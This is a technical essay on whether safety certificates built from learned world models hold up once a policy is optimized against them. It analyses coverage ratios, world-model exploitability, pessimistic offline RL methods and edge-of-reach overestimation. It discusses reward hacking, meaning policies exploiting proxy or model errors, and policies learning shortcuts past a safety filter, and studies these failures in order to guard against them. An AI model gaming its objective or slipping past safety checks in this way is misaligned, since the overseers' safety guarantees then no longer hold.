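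Coverage ratios can be enormous. A random driver in LatentSafe's driving task has 847 billion steering sequences to choose from. If every sequence led to a different state, a policy that always followed one sequence would reach its final state 847 billion times as often as the random driver does. The true ratio is much smaller because different sequences often lead to the same states. But Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, warn that in continuous state spaces the ratio can quickly grow until the guarantee is vacuous. They distinguish full coverage, where the ratio is bounded for every policy, from partial coverage, where it is bounded for one good policy that the learner aims to match. Full coverage would solve the problem, but it requires data from every state that any policy might reach, including accidents.

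Other definitions of coverage are easier to satisfy. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) averages coverage over all models that are plausible given the data, instead of taking the worst of them. But the guarantee then also becomes an average over plausible models, as Uehara and Sun acknowledge for their own Bayesian method, so it may not hold in the particular environment where a robot operates.

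*Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026) replaces the ratio with a distance. Let μ be the model's average error under a policy that imitates the demonstrations, κ the distance between that policy's states and the demonstrated ones, and ν the distance between the new policy's imagined runs and the expert's real ones. The model's average error under the new policy is then at most μ + 2κ + 2ν. This bound stays finite even if the new policy visits states with no data. But with μ = 0.001 and both distances at 0.01, the bound is 0.041 per step, and over 100 steps the allowance is 4.1. For the bound to be useful in a certificate, the new policy's behavior would have to be almost indistinguishable from the demonstrations.

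Even the average total variation is hard to measure. Nobody can compute it from a recording, which contains only one sample from the distribution of next states for each state and action. Ross and Bagnell substitute the KL divergence, the expected difference between the true log-probability of the next state and the model's. Average total variation is at most the square root of half the average KL divergence, so guaranteeing an average of 0.001 this way requires a KL divergence of no more than two millionths. Developers can reduce the KL divergence in training without knowing its size, but they need to know it to issue a certificate. The loss they observe is the KL divergence plus the environment's own randomness. To subtract that randomness, they would have to know it to about six decimal places.

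### Reversed rankings

A developer might accept a model that gets failure rates wrong, as long as a policy that looks better in the model is never worse in reality. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* investigates when this is possible. It calls two transition models exploitable if there are policies π and π′ such that π is strictly better than π′ under one model and strictly worse under the other. If one of the models is reality and the other is the world model, switching to the policy that looks better in the world model makes things worse in reality.

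The definition follows the one for rewards in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022). Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1 point. If the designer rewards only the attic and the bedroom, the proxy reward misses some distinctions but never reverses one, so Skalse and colleagues call it unhackable. They call the proxy hackable if the designer rewards only the attic, because the robot then prefers cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, although cleaning those two is worth twice as much.

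A developer could tolerate a world model that was imperfect in the same way as the first proxy. It might rate two policies as equal when one is better, but it would never rank the worse one higher. Theorem 1 of *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* rules this out for large sets of policies, meaning sets that contain some policy together with every small adjustment of its action probabilities. On such a set, if two models don't rank all policies identically, and neither gives every policy the same value, then they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

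The reason is geometric. In a finite environment, a policy is a list of probabilities, one for each action in each state, so it can be treated as a point in space. Each model assigns a value to every point, like heights on a map, and the gradient gives the direction of steepest climb. Where the two models' gradients point in different directions, some small step raises the value under one model and lowers it under the other, so the models rank the policies before and after the step in opposite order. This can be avoided only if the gradients point in the same direction everywhere, which means the two maps have the same contour lines and the models rank all policies identically. If the models rank policies identically in one small region, they do so everywhere, because each model's value is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, and the behaviour of such a function in a small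 region determines the whole function.

Corollary 1 applies the theorem to world models. Corollary 2 extends it to the set of policies within a fixed distance of the optimum, however short, and to the set of nearly deterministic policies, because both sets are still large in the required sense. A developer therefore can't avoid the result by considering only good policies, even though no sensible training run ends with a terrible one.

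Skalse and colleagues proved that if the designer allows only finitely many policies, a useful unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects this theorem by adding a mild condition, and shows that no such guarantee holds for world models. The proof for rewards doesn't carry over because a policy's value is linear in the reward but not in the transition probabilities, which also have to be non-negative and sum to 1. The paper gives a counterexample with two states, two actions and three policies. One policy earns the reward on every step, one never does, and the third earns it in only one of the two states. Every possible transition model ranks these policies in the same order, so there is no pair of models that differ harmlessly in their rankings.

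The counterexample refutes a general theorem, but it doesn't show that finite sets of policies are dangerous, and a developer with those three policies has nothing to worry about. Model accuracy can protect a finite set. If the true values of any two policies differ by more than twice the gap in Lobel and Parr's bound, the model ranks them correctly. This protection is limited because the bound needs an error limit that holds in every state, and because neural network policies vary almost continuously.

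### How far ahead can the model look?

Some ranking reversals are too small to matter. *Dual-Frontier* constructs a case in which an arbitrarily small error reverses the ranking of two actions. For instance, if two ways of lifting a bag spill in 1.00% and 1.01% of runs, a model that swaps the two rates has an error of 0.0001. Optimization in that model moves steadily toward the worse method, but the total harm is one extra spill in 10,000 runs.

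*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore adds a tolerance ε. Two models are ε-exploitable if they disagree about a pair of policies by more than ε each, so that one prefers π by more than ε and the other prefers π′ by more than ε. If that happens, the two models must differ by more than ε on the value of at least one of the two policies. Keeping Lobel and Parr's bound at or below ε therefore rules it out, and solving for the horizon gives

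H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

Rewards again lie between 0 and 1, and δ is the largest error in any state. The effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter much to the value. If this horizon is at most H, the model does not reverse the order of any two policies by more than ε.

For ε = 1, a disagreement worth one full step of reward, and δ = 0.01, the square root is √400 = 20 and H = (2 + 20)/2 = 11. For ε = 0.1, H is (1.1 + √40.81)/2, or about 3.7. Better models extend the horizon slowly:

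| Largest error δ | Safe horizon for ε = 1 | Safe horizon for ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 3.7 |
| 0.001 | 33 | 11 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 32 |

Keeping the same guarantee over a horizon ten times as long requires a model about a hundred times as accurate. With the common discount factor of 0.99, which gives an effective horizon of 100 steps, the model's error would have to be as low as about 0.0001 everywhere.

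The formula is exact for the worst case. In the example that proves it, one action keeps the agent in the only rewarding state, the other makes it leave with probability δ, and the world model swaps the two actions. Typical errors cause smaller reversals. In two three-state examples found by computer search, with γ = 0.9 and values of at most 10, the largest actual reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, while the theorem's bounds were 8.79 and 8.52. In another example, a world model that mixed 30% random noise into the true transitions caused no reversals among the policies considered, though the theorem allowed reversals of up to 5.58.

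These proofs cover only finite sets of states and actions, but a robot's cameras and motors are continuous. The theorem proves that a reversed pair exists, but not that training will find it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), a paper on reward hacking, calls the ranking-based definition of an unhackable reward too restrictive because almost no proxy satisfies it. The same objection applies to world models.

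More importantly, a safety certificate puts a limit on a policy's failure rate, and a developer can rank policies correctly without knowing whether any of them is safe enough to deploy. Suppose two policies fail in 0.2% and 0.5% of runs in the model, but in 5% and 8% of runs in reality. The model ranks them correctly, so it is not exploitable in the paper's sense, but a certificate that the failure rate is below 1% is false for both. If the model instead swaps two policies' failure rates of 0.3% and 0.4%, it is exploitable, but the same certificate is true for both.

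### Certificates for a whole set of models

One kind of certificate survives optimization pressure. The developer defines an uncertainty set of models and proves that the system is safe under every one of them, rather than just one. If reality is in the set, the proof holds no matter how the policy was produced or how long it trained against one of the models, because the proof doesn't depend on that model being right.

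*Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues, 2019) builds a safety filter on this principle. It describes the system with a linear model, x′ = Ax + Bu + w + noise, where x is the state, u is the control input and w is the error in the linear part. The key assumption is that, with a chosen probability, w lies in a known set W for all states and inputs at once.

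Suppose first that the model is perfect and there is no noise. A learned controller proposes an input. The filter then searches for a plan that starts with this input, obeys all limits for the next N steps, and ends in a terminal set, a region where a simple controller is known to keep the system safe forever. For a car, the terminal set could be driving straight along the middle of the road. If such a plan exists, the filter applies the proposed input. Otherwise, it applies the closest input for which a plan does exist. If there is a plan at the start, there is one at every later step, because the rest of the previous plan, extended by the simple controller, still works.

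With an imperfect model, the real state drifts away from the plan. Wabersich and colleagues add a feedback controller that pulls it back, and compute a "tube" around the plan that contains the real state with a given probability. One part of the tube allows for the worst possible sequence of errors in W, and the other for random noise. If each part holds with 99% probability, the tube holds with about 98%. When planning, the filter moves the limits inwards by the width of the tube. If the plan stays within these tighter limits, the real system stays within the original ones with the tube's probability.

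The theorem covers any sequence of proposed inputs, so it holds however long a policy trains against the filter. Even if the policy learns shortcuts that get past it, as one trained with LatentSafe switched on might, every input that passes still comes with a plan that tolerates all errors in W. However, the guarantee applies to each step separately. A 98% guarantee allows a 60-step drive to spend an average of 1.2 steps outside the limits.

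Wabersich and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated car learning to follow a winding path without straying more than a metre from the middle of a narrow road. They fitted the model to 30 seconds of driving and planned 3 seconds ahead, with a 98% tube. Without the filter, the learning algorithm left the road in many of its first 30 attempts. With the filter, it stayed on the road in all 30. The filter's interventions made learning slightly slower and the final controller slightly worse on average. Making room for the tube reduced the permitted distance from the middle from 1 metre to 0.87, and the maximum acceleration from 2 metres per second squared to 0.44.

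### Can anyone check the assumption?

The guarantee now depends on W. For a linear system, Wabersich and colleagues derive W from Bayesian regression, which yields a region that contains the true coefficients (48 in the car's model) with a chosen probability. The method requires that the real system is linear, the prior is reasonable, and the recordings are varied enough. The simulated car isn't linear, so even this example relies on the error set being wide enough to cover the difference. The error of a linear model can also grow without limit far from the data, so Wabersich and colleagues must also assume that it stays bounded outside a large region.

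For nonlinear systems, they suggest computing the largest error on a grid of states and inputs. The car has six state variables and two inputs, so ten grid points for each give 100 million combinations. The same spacing for the 544-entry latent in Mootz and colleagues' driving task would need 10^544 points, and measuring the error would also require a way to put the real world into each of those states. Another option is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that comes with error bars. The error bars are reliable if the true dynamics meet a precise smoothness condition, but the developer has to assume a limit on how rough the dynamics are, since a finite dataset can't rule out a sudden change between two recorded points.

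Learning theory has the same gap. Uehara and Sun's method also guards against a whole set of models, and it assumes that the true model is in the class the learner considers. For a Bayesian regression with 48 coefficients, people can at least debate whether that assumption holds. For a video model with 5 billion parameters, nobody knows how to compute a comparable region of plausible parameters, and nobody expects any parameter setting to reproduce reality exactly. Pessimistic penalties for uncertain predictions approximate the worst case over a set of plausible models, but without a proof that the set contains reality.

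Testing on held-out data can limit only the average rate of errors outside W, not rule them out for every state. If 10,000 held-out transitions contain no such errors, then with 95% confidence they occur on at most 0.03% of steps in similar data. A policy that visits the bad states 20 times as often might meet them on 0.6% of its steps, and in up to 60% of its 100-step runs. A guarantee based on testing therefore depends on the coverage ratio again. Conformal bounds have the same weakness, and *When World Models Lie* offers no formal guarantee for its filter.

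Rare events make testing even harder. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (Akshay, Bansal and Mahla, 2026) studies certificates that a policy will eventually reach its goal. The policy is fixed, so optimization plays no part. The certificate gives each state a number that must fall, on average, with every step until the goal. The paper proves that no number of samples is always enough to learn or check such a certificate, because the samples may miss a rare but crucial transition. If that transition has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring from a particular state, a developer needs about 3 million samples from that state to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

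The problem becomes solvable if the developer knows a lower bound on the probabilities of all possible transitions. A certificate from a sufficiently accurate learned model then also holds in reality, and Akshay and colleagues calculate how accurate the model has to be. In their experiments, certificates often remained valid with models much less accurate than the calculation requires. But the lower bound has to come from knowledge of the system, such as the failure rate of a component, not from the samples.

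A cautious developer could respond by making W very large, but this would widen the tube and further tighten the limits for planning. Eventually the tube would be wider than the road, and the method could not certify any plan because none would satisfy the limits.

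## Do pessimistic penalties keep an optimized policy where the model is right?

With a single error set W, every plan must allow for the worst error anywhere, even a plan that stays where the model is accurate. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from a fixed dataset with no new interaction. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers in this field developed several methods that instead penalize a policy only for the doubtful predictions it relies on. They wanted good task performance rather than safety certificates, but some of their methods come with a proof that the optimized policy's true return is at least as high as a value computed in the model. A guarantee of that form would survive optimization pressure if its assumptions held.

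### A price on uncertain steps

*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) replaces the reward r(s, a) with r(s, a) − λu(s, a), where u estimates the model's error for that state and action, and λ sets how heavily that error is penalized. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy in the model on the reduced reward.

To find out how large λ has to be, imagine runs that follow the model for the first j steps and reality from then on. With j = 0 the whole run is real, and as j grows it turns into a pure model run. A run with j model steps and a run with j + 1 differ in a single transition. Their returns differ only because the model and reality lead to next states with different true values. Let G(s, a) be the average true value of the model's next state minus that of the real next state. Adding up the differences gives

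return in the model − true return = γ × (expected discounted sum of G along runs in the model)

Nobody can compute G, because it depends on the policy's values in the real environment, as *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) points out. An upper limit is enough, though. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, true values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so G is at most the total variation error divided by 1 − γ. Now suppose that u(s, a) is at least the total variation error for every state and action. With λ = γ/(1 − γ), the deductions then add up to at least the gap between the two returns, and

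true return ≥ return in the model − λ × (expected discounted sum of u)

The right-hand side is the penalized return that the algorithm maximizes. The inequality holds for every policy at once, so it still holds however hard the optimizer searches. The coverage ratio from Ross and Bagnell's bound doesn't appear here, because the method evaluates u on the steps that the optimized policy itself takes in the model. But the penalty is large. At γ = 0.99, λ is 99, so an error of 0.01 on one step subtracts 0.99 from a reward that can't exceed 1.

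Yu and colleagues also bound how much return the penalty can sacrifice. For any policy π, the learned policy's true return is at least π's true return minus 2λ times π's expected discounted sum of u. Half of this maximum loss comes from the penalty itself, and the other half allows for the model underestimating π's return. If π is the policy that collected the data, the model should be accurate on the steps π takes, so the learned policy should do about as well as π or better.

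### Choosing λ

Suppose an optimizer compares two plans, and u is each plan's total penalty before it is multiplied by λ. Plan A has a return of 10 both in the model and in reality, with u = 0.5. Plan B has a return of 14 in the model but 2 in reality, with u = 1. The penalized returns are 10 − 0.5λ for Plan A and 14 − λ for Plan B.

| λ | Penalized return of A | Penalized return of B | Optimizer picks | Is B's penalized return at most its true return? |
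|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 14 | B | no |
| 4 | 8 | 10 | B | no |
| 9 | 5.5 | 5 | A | no |
| 12 | 4 | 2 | A | yes |

The optimizer picks B until λ exceeds 8, and the bound holds for B only from λ = 12. A developer who looks only at results would be happy with λ = 9, since the optimizer then picks A and earns 10. But a longer search might turn up plan C, with a return of 15 in the model, a true return of 3 and u = 1. At λ = 9, C's penalized return is 6, so the optimizer picks it, and the supposed lower bound of 6 is twice C's true return. At λ = 12, the optimizer would have stayed with A. So a λ that works for the tested plans can fail when the search widens, and calculating the threshold of 12 requires knowing B's true return.

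Raising λ also can't change which plan the optimizer prefers if u is the same for both. If u were 0.5 for both A and B, B would stay 4 points ahead at every λ. From λ = 24 the bound would hold, and a certificate that B earns at least 2 would be true, but the optimizer would still reject A, which is worth 10.

In the MOPO experiments, u comes from an ensemble of separately trained models. Each model predicts an average and a spread for the next state, and u is the largest of these spreads. Yu and colleagues say that this estimator "lacks theoretical guarantees", so the λ from the proof no longer applies. For most benchmark datasets, they tried λ = 1 and λ = 5 with imagined rollouts of one or five steps, and reported the combination with the best final performance. *COMBO* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2021), a later paper by some of the same researchers, objects to such tuning when it uses rollouts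 in the real environment, because offline learning is supposed to do without them. For a certificate, tuning with real rollouts has the same drawback as Ross and Bagnell's repeated data collection, since uncertified policies have to run in the real environment.

The penalty made a large difference in some tasks. In one, a simulated running robot called the half-cheetah had to learn to jump from recordings made while it was rewarded only for running. Its average return was 4,017 with the penalty and −981 without it, and the unpenalized results varied widely between training runs. The return was 3,819 when the penalty used the model's true error, which is possible only in a simulator, so the rough estimate did no worse than the true error. On a standard half-cheetah dataset, which required less generalization, the return was about 6,400 with or without the penalty.

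In another task, MOPO used recordings of a four-legged robot running straight ahead to train it to run at an angle. It did well at 30 degrees and fairly well at 45, but at 90 degrees its average return was −503, while the best recorded run would have earned 839. The penalty lowers the estimated return of unfamiliar behaviour, but the optimizer still produces a policy when the task requires such behaviour.

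The promise to match the data-collecting policy didn't always hold either. D4RL is a standard collection of offline datasets, mostly from simulated robots, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. On one dataset that mixes expert and mediocre runs of a one-legged hopper, plain imitation of the recorded actions scored 111.9, MOPO scored 23.7, and a nearly identical method without the penalty scored 56.0. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also criticizes MOPO for often missing expert-level performance even when the dataset contains it.

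### Ending the run where the data ends

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a cutoff instead of a graded penalty. It calls a state-action pair known if the model's total variation error there can be guaranteed to be at most α, and unknown otherwise. In the pessimistic model, an unknown pair sends the run to an extra state called HALT, where it stays and earns the lowest possible reward at every step.

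If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the model has the right distribution of starting states, any policy's value in the pessimistic model exceeds its true value by at most 2γα/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.99 and α = 0.001, this bound is about 20, while values can range from −100 to 100.

The pessimistic model can underrate a policy by much more than that. If a policy would reach its first unknown pair after 10 real steps, the underestimate can grow by up to 181 points. If it would get there after 300 steps, the maximum is only 10 points, because the remaining rewards are by then heavily discounted.

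MOPO's penalty lets a policy leave the region where the model is right, because the policy can visit an uncertain state if the predicted reward outweighs the penalty. Yu and colleagues count this as a potential advantage over MOReL, whose imagined runs can't return from HALT. The bound would still hold for such visits if u were correct and λ large enough, but they are where it is most likely to fail when u is rough and λ is tuned.

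MOReL has the same gap between theory and implementation. Kidambi and colleagues train four models and call a state-action pair unknown if any two of their predictions for it differ by more than a tunable threshold, so a pair can count as known even when all four models are wrong about it.

Still, they ran one of the more relevant tests of whether the computed number survives optimization. On four simulated robots, they compared the policy's value in the pessimistic model with its true return throughout training. The value in the model never rose substantially above the true return. When they trained in an ordinary learned model instead, performance on three of the robots could deteriorate after a few hundred updates, which they interpret as overexploitation of the model. Training without pessimism often did as well as the best earlier offline methods, though. The comparison used only datasets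 recorded by partly trained policies.

### Pessimism without an error estimate

COMBO doesn't need u. It works on Q(s, a), the expected return after taking action a in state s, and lowers this estimate for pairs that the policy visits more often in the model than the data does. If a table holds all the values, each update subtracts

β(ρ − d)/d_f

where ρ is the pair's share of the policy's imagined steps, d is its share of the data, and d_f is its share of the mixture of imagined and recorded steps used for training. Take a pair that makes up 2% of the imagined steps and 0.1% of the data. In an equal mixture, d_f is 1.05%, and COMBO subtracts 1.8β. If the two shares were reversed, it would add 1.8β. The deduction therefore depends on how far the policy has moved from the data, whether or not the model is wrong there.

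Yu and colleagues prove that for a large enough β, the estimated value, averaged over the starting states, is at most the true value. How large β must be depends on the model's error and the amount of data, so choosing it raises the same difficulty as choosing λ. They avoid tuning in the real environment by picking the settings that give imagined pairs the lowest values relative to recorded ones, but the estimates could still be above the true values.

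Another COMBO theorem concerns "safe policy improvement", where "safe" means that, with high probability, the learned policy's return is at most a small amount ζ below that of the data-collecting policy. If the data came from a robot arm that spilled candy in one run out of five, a new policy that spilled just as often could meet this bound.

COMBO did better than its predecessors, MOPO and MOReL, on tasks that differed from the recorded ones. Its return for making the half-cheetah jump was 5,309, compared with 4,017 for MOPO and 3,229 for MOReL. Using recordings of a robot arm opening a door, COMBO trained the arm to close it, and the arm succeeded in 98% of trials, compared with 66% for MOPO and 43% for MOReL. Yu and colleagues think the older methods did worse because their uncertainty estimates were unreliable.

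*RAMBO-RL* (2022) trains the policy to raise its return while adversarially training the model's transitions to lower it. Both RAMBO and MOPO can be seen as approximate ways to choose the policy that does best under the worst model consistent with the data. As with the error set W in Wabersich and colleagues' filter, this gives a guarantee only if the set of models considered contains the true one, and adversarial training doesn't prove that it does.

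Guo, Shao and Geng (2022), in *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief*, argue that penalties on the reward are too cautious, because a model may be unsure which of several states comes next even when all of them lead to much the same outcome. For example, a robot clearing a table may not know which way up a sponge will land, but it can pick the sponge up either way. Their method draws N plausible predictions at each step and continues from the k-th worst for the policy. With N = 10 and k = 2, the chosen prediction most often falls around the 11th percentile. The method beat earlier ones on 9 of 18 D4RL datasets without retuning for each dataset. The resulting estimate is cautious but no longer a lower bound, because the truth may be worse than the prediction used.

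### What partial coverage guarantees

Uehara and Sun study the same worst-case principle without the approximations. Their method keeps all the models in a chosen class that fit the recorded transitions well enough, finds each policy's lowest value under those models, and selects the policy whose lowest value is highest.

If the true model is in the set, the selected policy's true value is at least its lowest value over the set. That lowest value is at least as high as the lowest value of any other policy π, because otherwise the method would have selected π. If the data covers π, then π's lowest value is close to its true value, because all the models in the set fit the data and so roughly agree about what happens when π runs. The selected policy therefore does nearly as well as any policy that the data covers, including policies that nobody has run.

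This argument depends on π's coverage ratio, not on the optimized policy's, for which Ross and Bagnell had to assume the worst case. Suppose that π completes a 100-step task without failure in 95% of runs and visits each state-action pair at most twice as often as the data does. If every model in the set has an average error of at most 0.0001 on the data, the allowance is 100 × 2 × 0.0001 = 0.02, or 2 percentage points, and the optimized policy succeeds in at least 93% of runs. But if the best covered policy succeeds in only 80%, the guarantee is 78%. The guarantee depends on which policies the data covers, so someone still has to check whether the guaranteed success rate is high enough.

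Extra knowledge about the system can make coverage much easier to achieve. In a machine with ten independent parts, a policy might put each part in some state twice as often as the data does. The combined state would occur 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as often under the policy as in the data. Uehara and Sun can measure coverage part by part if the learner knows which parts influence which, and the ratio stays at 2.

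No algorithm can entirely remove the dependence on coverage. Kidambi and colleagues construct environments in which the best policy spends a small share of its time on state-action pairs missing from the data. They prove that any method that learns only from that data must lose value at least in proportion to this share, up to a logarithmic factor. Better data also helped in their experiments. MOReL scored 3,642 on the hopper task after training on data from a partly trained policy, but only 2,354 with the same amount of data from random motion.

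### Are the penalties necessary?

In late 2025, *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* presented NEUBAY, a method that drops the penalty. The paper illustrates the idea with a game where the policy pulls one of two levers each turn. The first lever gives a reward half the time, and the dataset contains no pulls of the second. An ensemble's predictions vary about ten times as much for the second lever as for the first, so a policy trained with a large penalty never pulls the second. NEUBAY's policy, which remembers earlier turns and has trained on many plausible models, tries the second lever and then sticks with whichever is better. Over 100 turns, this test loses little reward if the second lever is worse and gains a lot if it is better. For the arm with the bag of candy, however, trying an action missing from the dataset might mean jerking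 the bag.

NEUBAY trains 100 models and uses one of them for each imagined rollout. It stops the rollout when the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the dataset, but it deducts nothing from the reward. In most tasks with a limit of 1,000 steps, the longest quarter of rollouts ran for at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task, whereas MOPO used rollouts of one or five steps on D4RL.

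Longer rollouts accumulate more prediction error, but they rely less on the learned estimate that stands in for all rewards after the rollout stops. This estimate tends to be too high for actions outside the data. With γ = 0.99, it keeps 95% of its weight after 5 steps but only 8% after 256. When the researchers lowered the stopping threshold to the 90th percentile of disagreement in the data, which ended rollouts sooner, the average score on D4RL's walking and running tasks fell from 80.1 to 22.5. Such overestimates can ruin a policy even if the model is perfect, so some of the benefit of penalties may be unrelated to model error.

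| Benchmark | NEUBAY, without penalties | Best conservative model-based method |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking and running, 12 datasets | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL walking and running, 9 datasets | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| D4RL robot hand, 6 datasets | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| D4RL maze navigation, 6 datasets | 28.8 | 64.9 |

On the first group, MOPO scores 70.3, RAMBO 68.9 and COMBO 66.8 in the same comparison. MOPO averaged only 36.6 on 12 D4RL datasets in Kidambi and colleagues' 2020 comparison, so tuning, implementation or the version of the data may matter more than whether a method uses a penalty.

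Adding a penalty to NEUBAY itself had very different effects on different datasets. On the first group, a small penalty left the average unchanged (80.4 at λ = 0.2) and a large one lowered it (57.4 at λ = 5). On recordings of a mediocre hopper, the right penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8, but in the mazes even λ = 0.04 cut the average on four tasks from 43.2 to 5.0. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 10 of the 18 datasets with poor or varied behaviour, but on only 3 of the 15 with narrow coverage.

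High benchmark scores evidently don't require a penalty. But NEUBAY still uses model disagreement to decide where to stop a rollout, and the researchers tuned two settings per dataset by testing policies in the true environment. NEUBAY also averages over plausible models, so it gives no lower bound on the true return. The paper suggests bringing penalties back where safety is critical.

### Return is not safety

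D4RL scores measure return, not safety. A walking robot that scores 80 on every run has the same average as one that scores 100 on four runs out of five and falls over immediately on the fifth. None of the comparisons above reports how often a policy violates a safety constraint. The number of test runs is also small for estimating that rate, with only 20 episodes per trained policy in the NEUBAY evaluation.

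The theory carries over to safety more easily than the scores do. If a run gets −1 for failing within T steps and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, all values lie between −1 and 0. MOPO's argument then works with λ = 1, and the true failure probability is at most the failure probability in the model plus the expected sum of u over the run. For example, if 1% of imagined runs fail and u averages 0.0002 over 100 steps, at most 3% of real runs fail. For MOReL, the developer counts HALT as a failure and adds Tα to the failure probability in the model. If 1% of imagined runs fail, another 1% reach an unknown pair, and α is 0.0001, the limit is again 3%. Both limits apply to any policy, however long it trained in the model. However, they require a true upper limit on the model's error, at every step for MOPO and on every known pair for MOReL, and an ensemble supplies only an estimate.

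A developer who wants such a certificate also has to keep the task reward out of the calculation. If reward and failures go into one sum, a policy can make up for a higher risk by finishing more tasks. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts MOReL's construction, but ends a run that reaches an unknown state with a reward of zero instead of a large negative one. That is cautious when ordinary steps earn positive rewards. But in the safety calculation, zero is the score of a run without failures, so an optimizer could improve the certificate by steering the policy straight into unknown states.

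## Can a certificate fail when the model is correct?

MOPO and MOReL use penalties on the assumption that a policy trained in a world model does badly because the model is wrong. If model error were the only cause, a perfect model would need no penalty and would give the best results. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the learned model with the benchmark's own simulator, and performance collapsed on most datasets.

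### States that training never corrects

The cause is the short rollouts that MOPO and similar methods use, which leave all later rewards to the learned estimate Q(s, a). For each imagined step from s to s′ with reward r, training makes the update

Q(s, a) ← r + γ Q(s′, π(s′))

This corrects the estimate at s using the estimate at s′. In a full-length episode, the next step starts from s′, so the estimate there gets corrected too. The last state of a short rollout has no next step, so its estimate isn't corrected. That does no harm if other rollouts pass through the same state before their last step. But if rollouts last k steps and a state is k steps from the nearest recorded state, every rollout that reaches it ends there, whatever the policy does. Sims and colleagues call such states edge-of-reach.

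A robot moves along a line with four positions, 0 to 3, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. It can step left, stay or step right. The only reward is 1 for each step it stays at position 0. Position 3 is a pit that the robot can't leave. The recordings cover positions 0 and 1, the model is perfect, and rollouts last two steps. A rollout from position 1 can reach the pit only on its last step, so the pit's value stays at whatever the untrained network gave it, say 20.

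| Position | True value | Learned value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 14.6 |
| 1 | 9 | 16.2 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 18 |
| 3 (pit) | 0 | 20 |

The best policy keeps the robot at position 0 forever, but the learned policy sends it into the pit, even though the model predicts every movement and reward correctly. If rollouts lasted three steps, the robot would also spend a step in the pit, and repeated updates would lower the pit's estimated value to 0.

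The policy chooses whatever has the highest estimate, so the errors that spread are mostly overestimates, even though an untrained guess may be too low as easily as too high.

If the values were stored in a table, the pit's value would stay at 20. In a neural network, all the estimates share the same weights, so raising the value of position 2 tends to raise the value of the pit, which raises the target for position 2 again. If the network's value for the pit is always 1.2 times its value for position 2, each round of updates multiplies the value of position 2 by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. After 300 rounds, that value has grown about ten-billion-fold.

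### The test with the true dynamics

Sims and colleagues used nine D4RL datasets from three simulated robots. "Medium" recordings come from a mediocre policy, "mixed" ones from the training of such a policy, and "medium-expert" ones from both a mediocre policy and an expert. A perfect model has no uncertainty to penalize, so the penalties become zero and methods that differ only in their penalty become identical. The first two columns of scores are for MOBILE, a leading penalty method, and the last two are for RAVL, the researchers' own method.

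| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
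| Walker2d medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

MOBILE's average falls from 96.7 to 38.5. Scores on two of the HalfCheetah datasets hardly change, though one of those entries may be an error, because the published table lists the same score and spread for both. It also lists a 7% drop for the first, where the scores imply 3%.

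The collapse is consistent with MOPO's theorem, which is about the return over whole runs. With a perfect model, the theorem guarantees that the true return is at least the return in the model, and the two are equal. But the algorithm maximizes a learned estimate of the return, and that estimate can be wrong even when the model is correct.

Sims and colleagues go too far in concluding that all existing methods of this kind fail even when the model has no error. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* points out that MOReL plans over up to 500 steps, so it depends much less on the estimate at the end. The test also doesn't cover COMBO, because COMBO's deduction depends on how far the policy has moved from the data and doesn't vanish when the model is right.

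### Is this what goes wrong with learned models too?

A perfect model is an artificial case, so the collapse there doesn't prove that the same problem dominates with a learned model. Sims and colleagues have three further pieces of evidence.

The first is the size of the estimated values, which climbed past 10¹⁰ during training in a learned model without a penalty. At γ = 0.99, a value can be at most 100 times the largest reward, so the model would have had to predict rewards of about 10⁸ per step. Its predicted rewards stayed below 10 and were no higher than the true ones. On the Walker2d medium-expert data, for example, both averaged 3.96. Inflated reward predictions therefore can't explain why the values grew so large.

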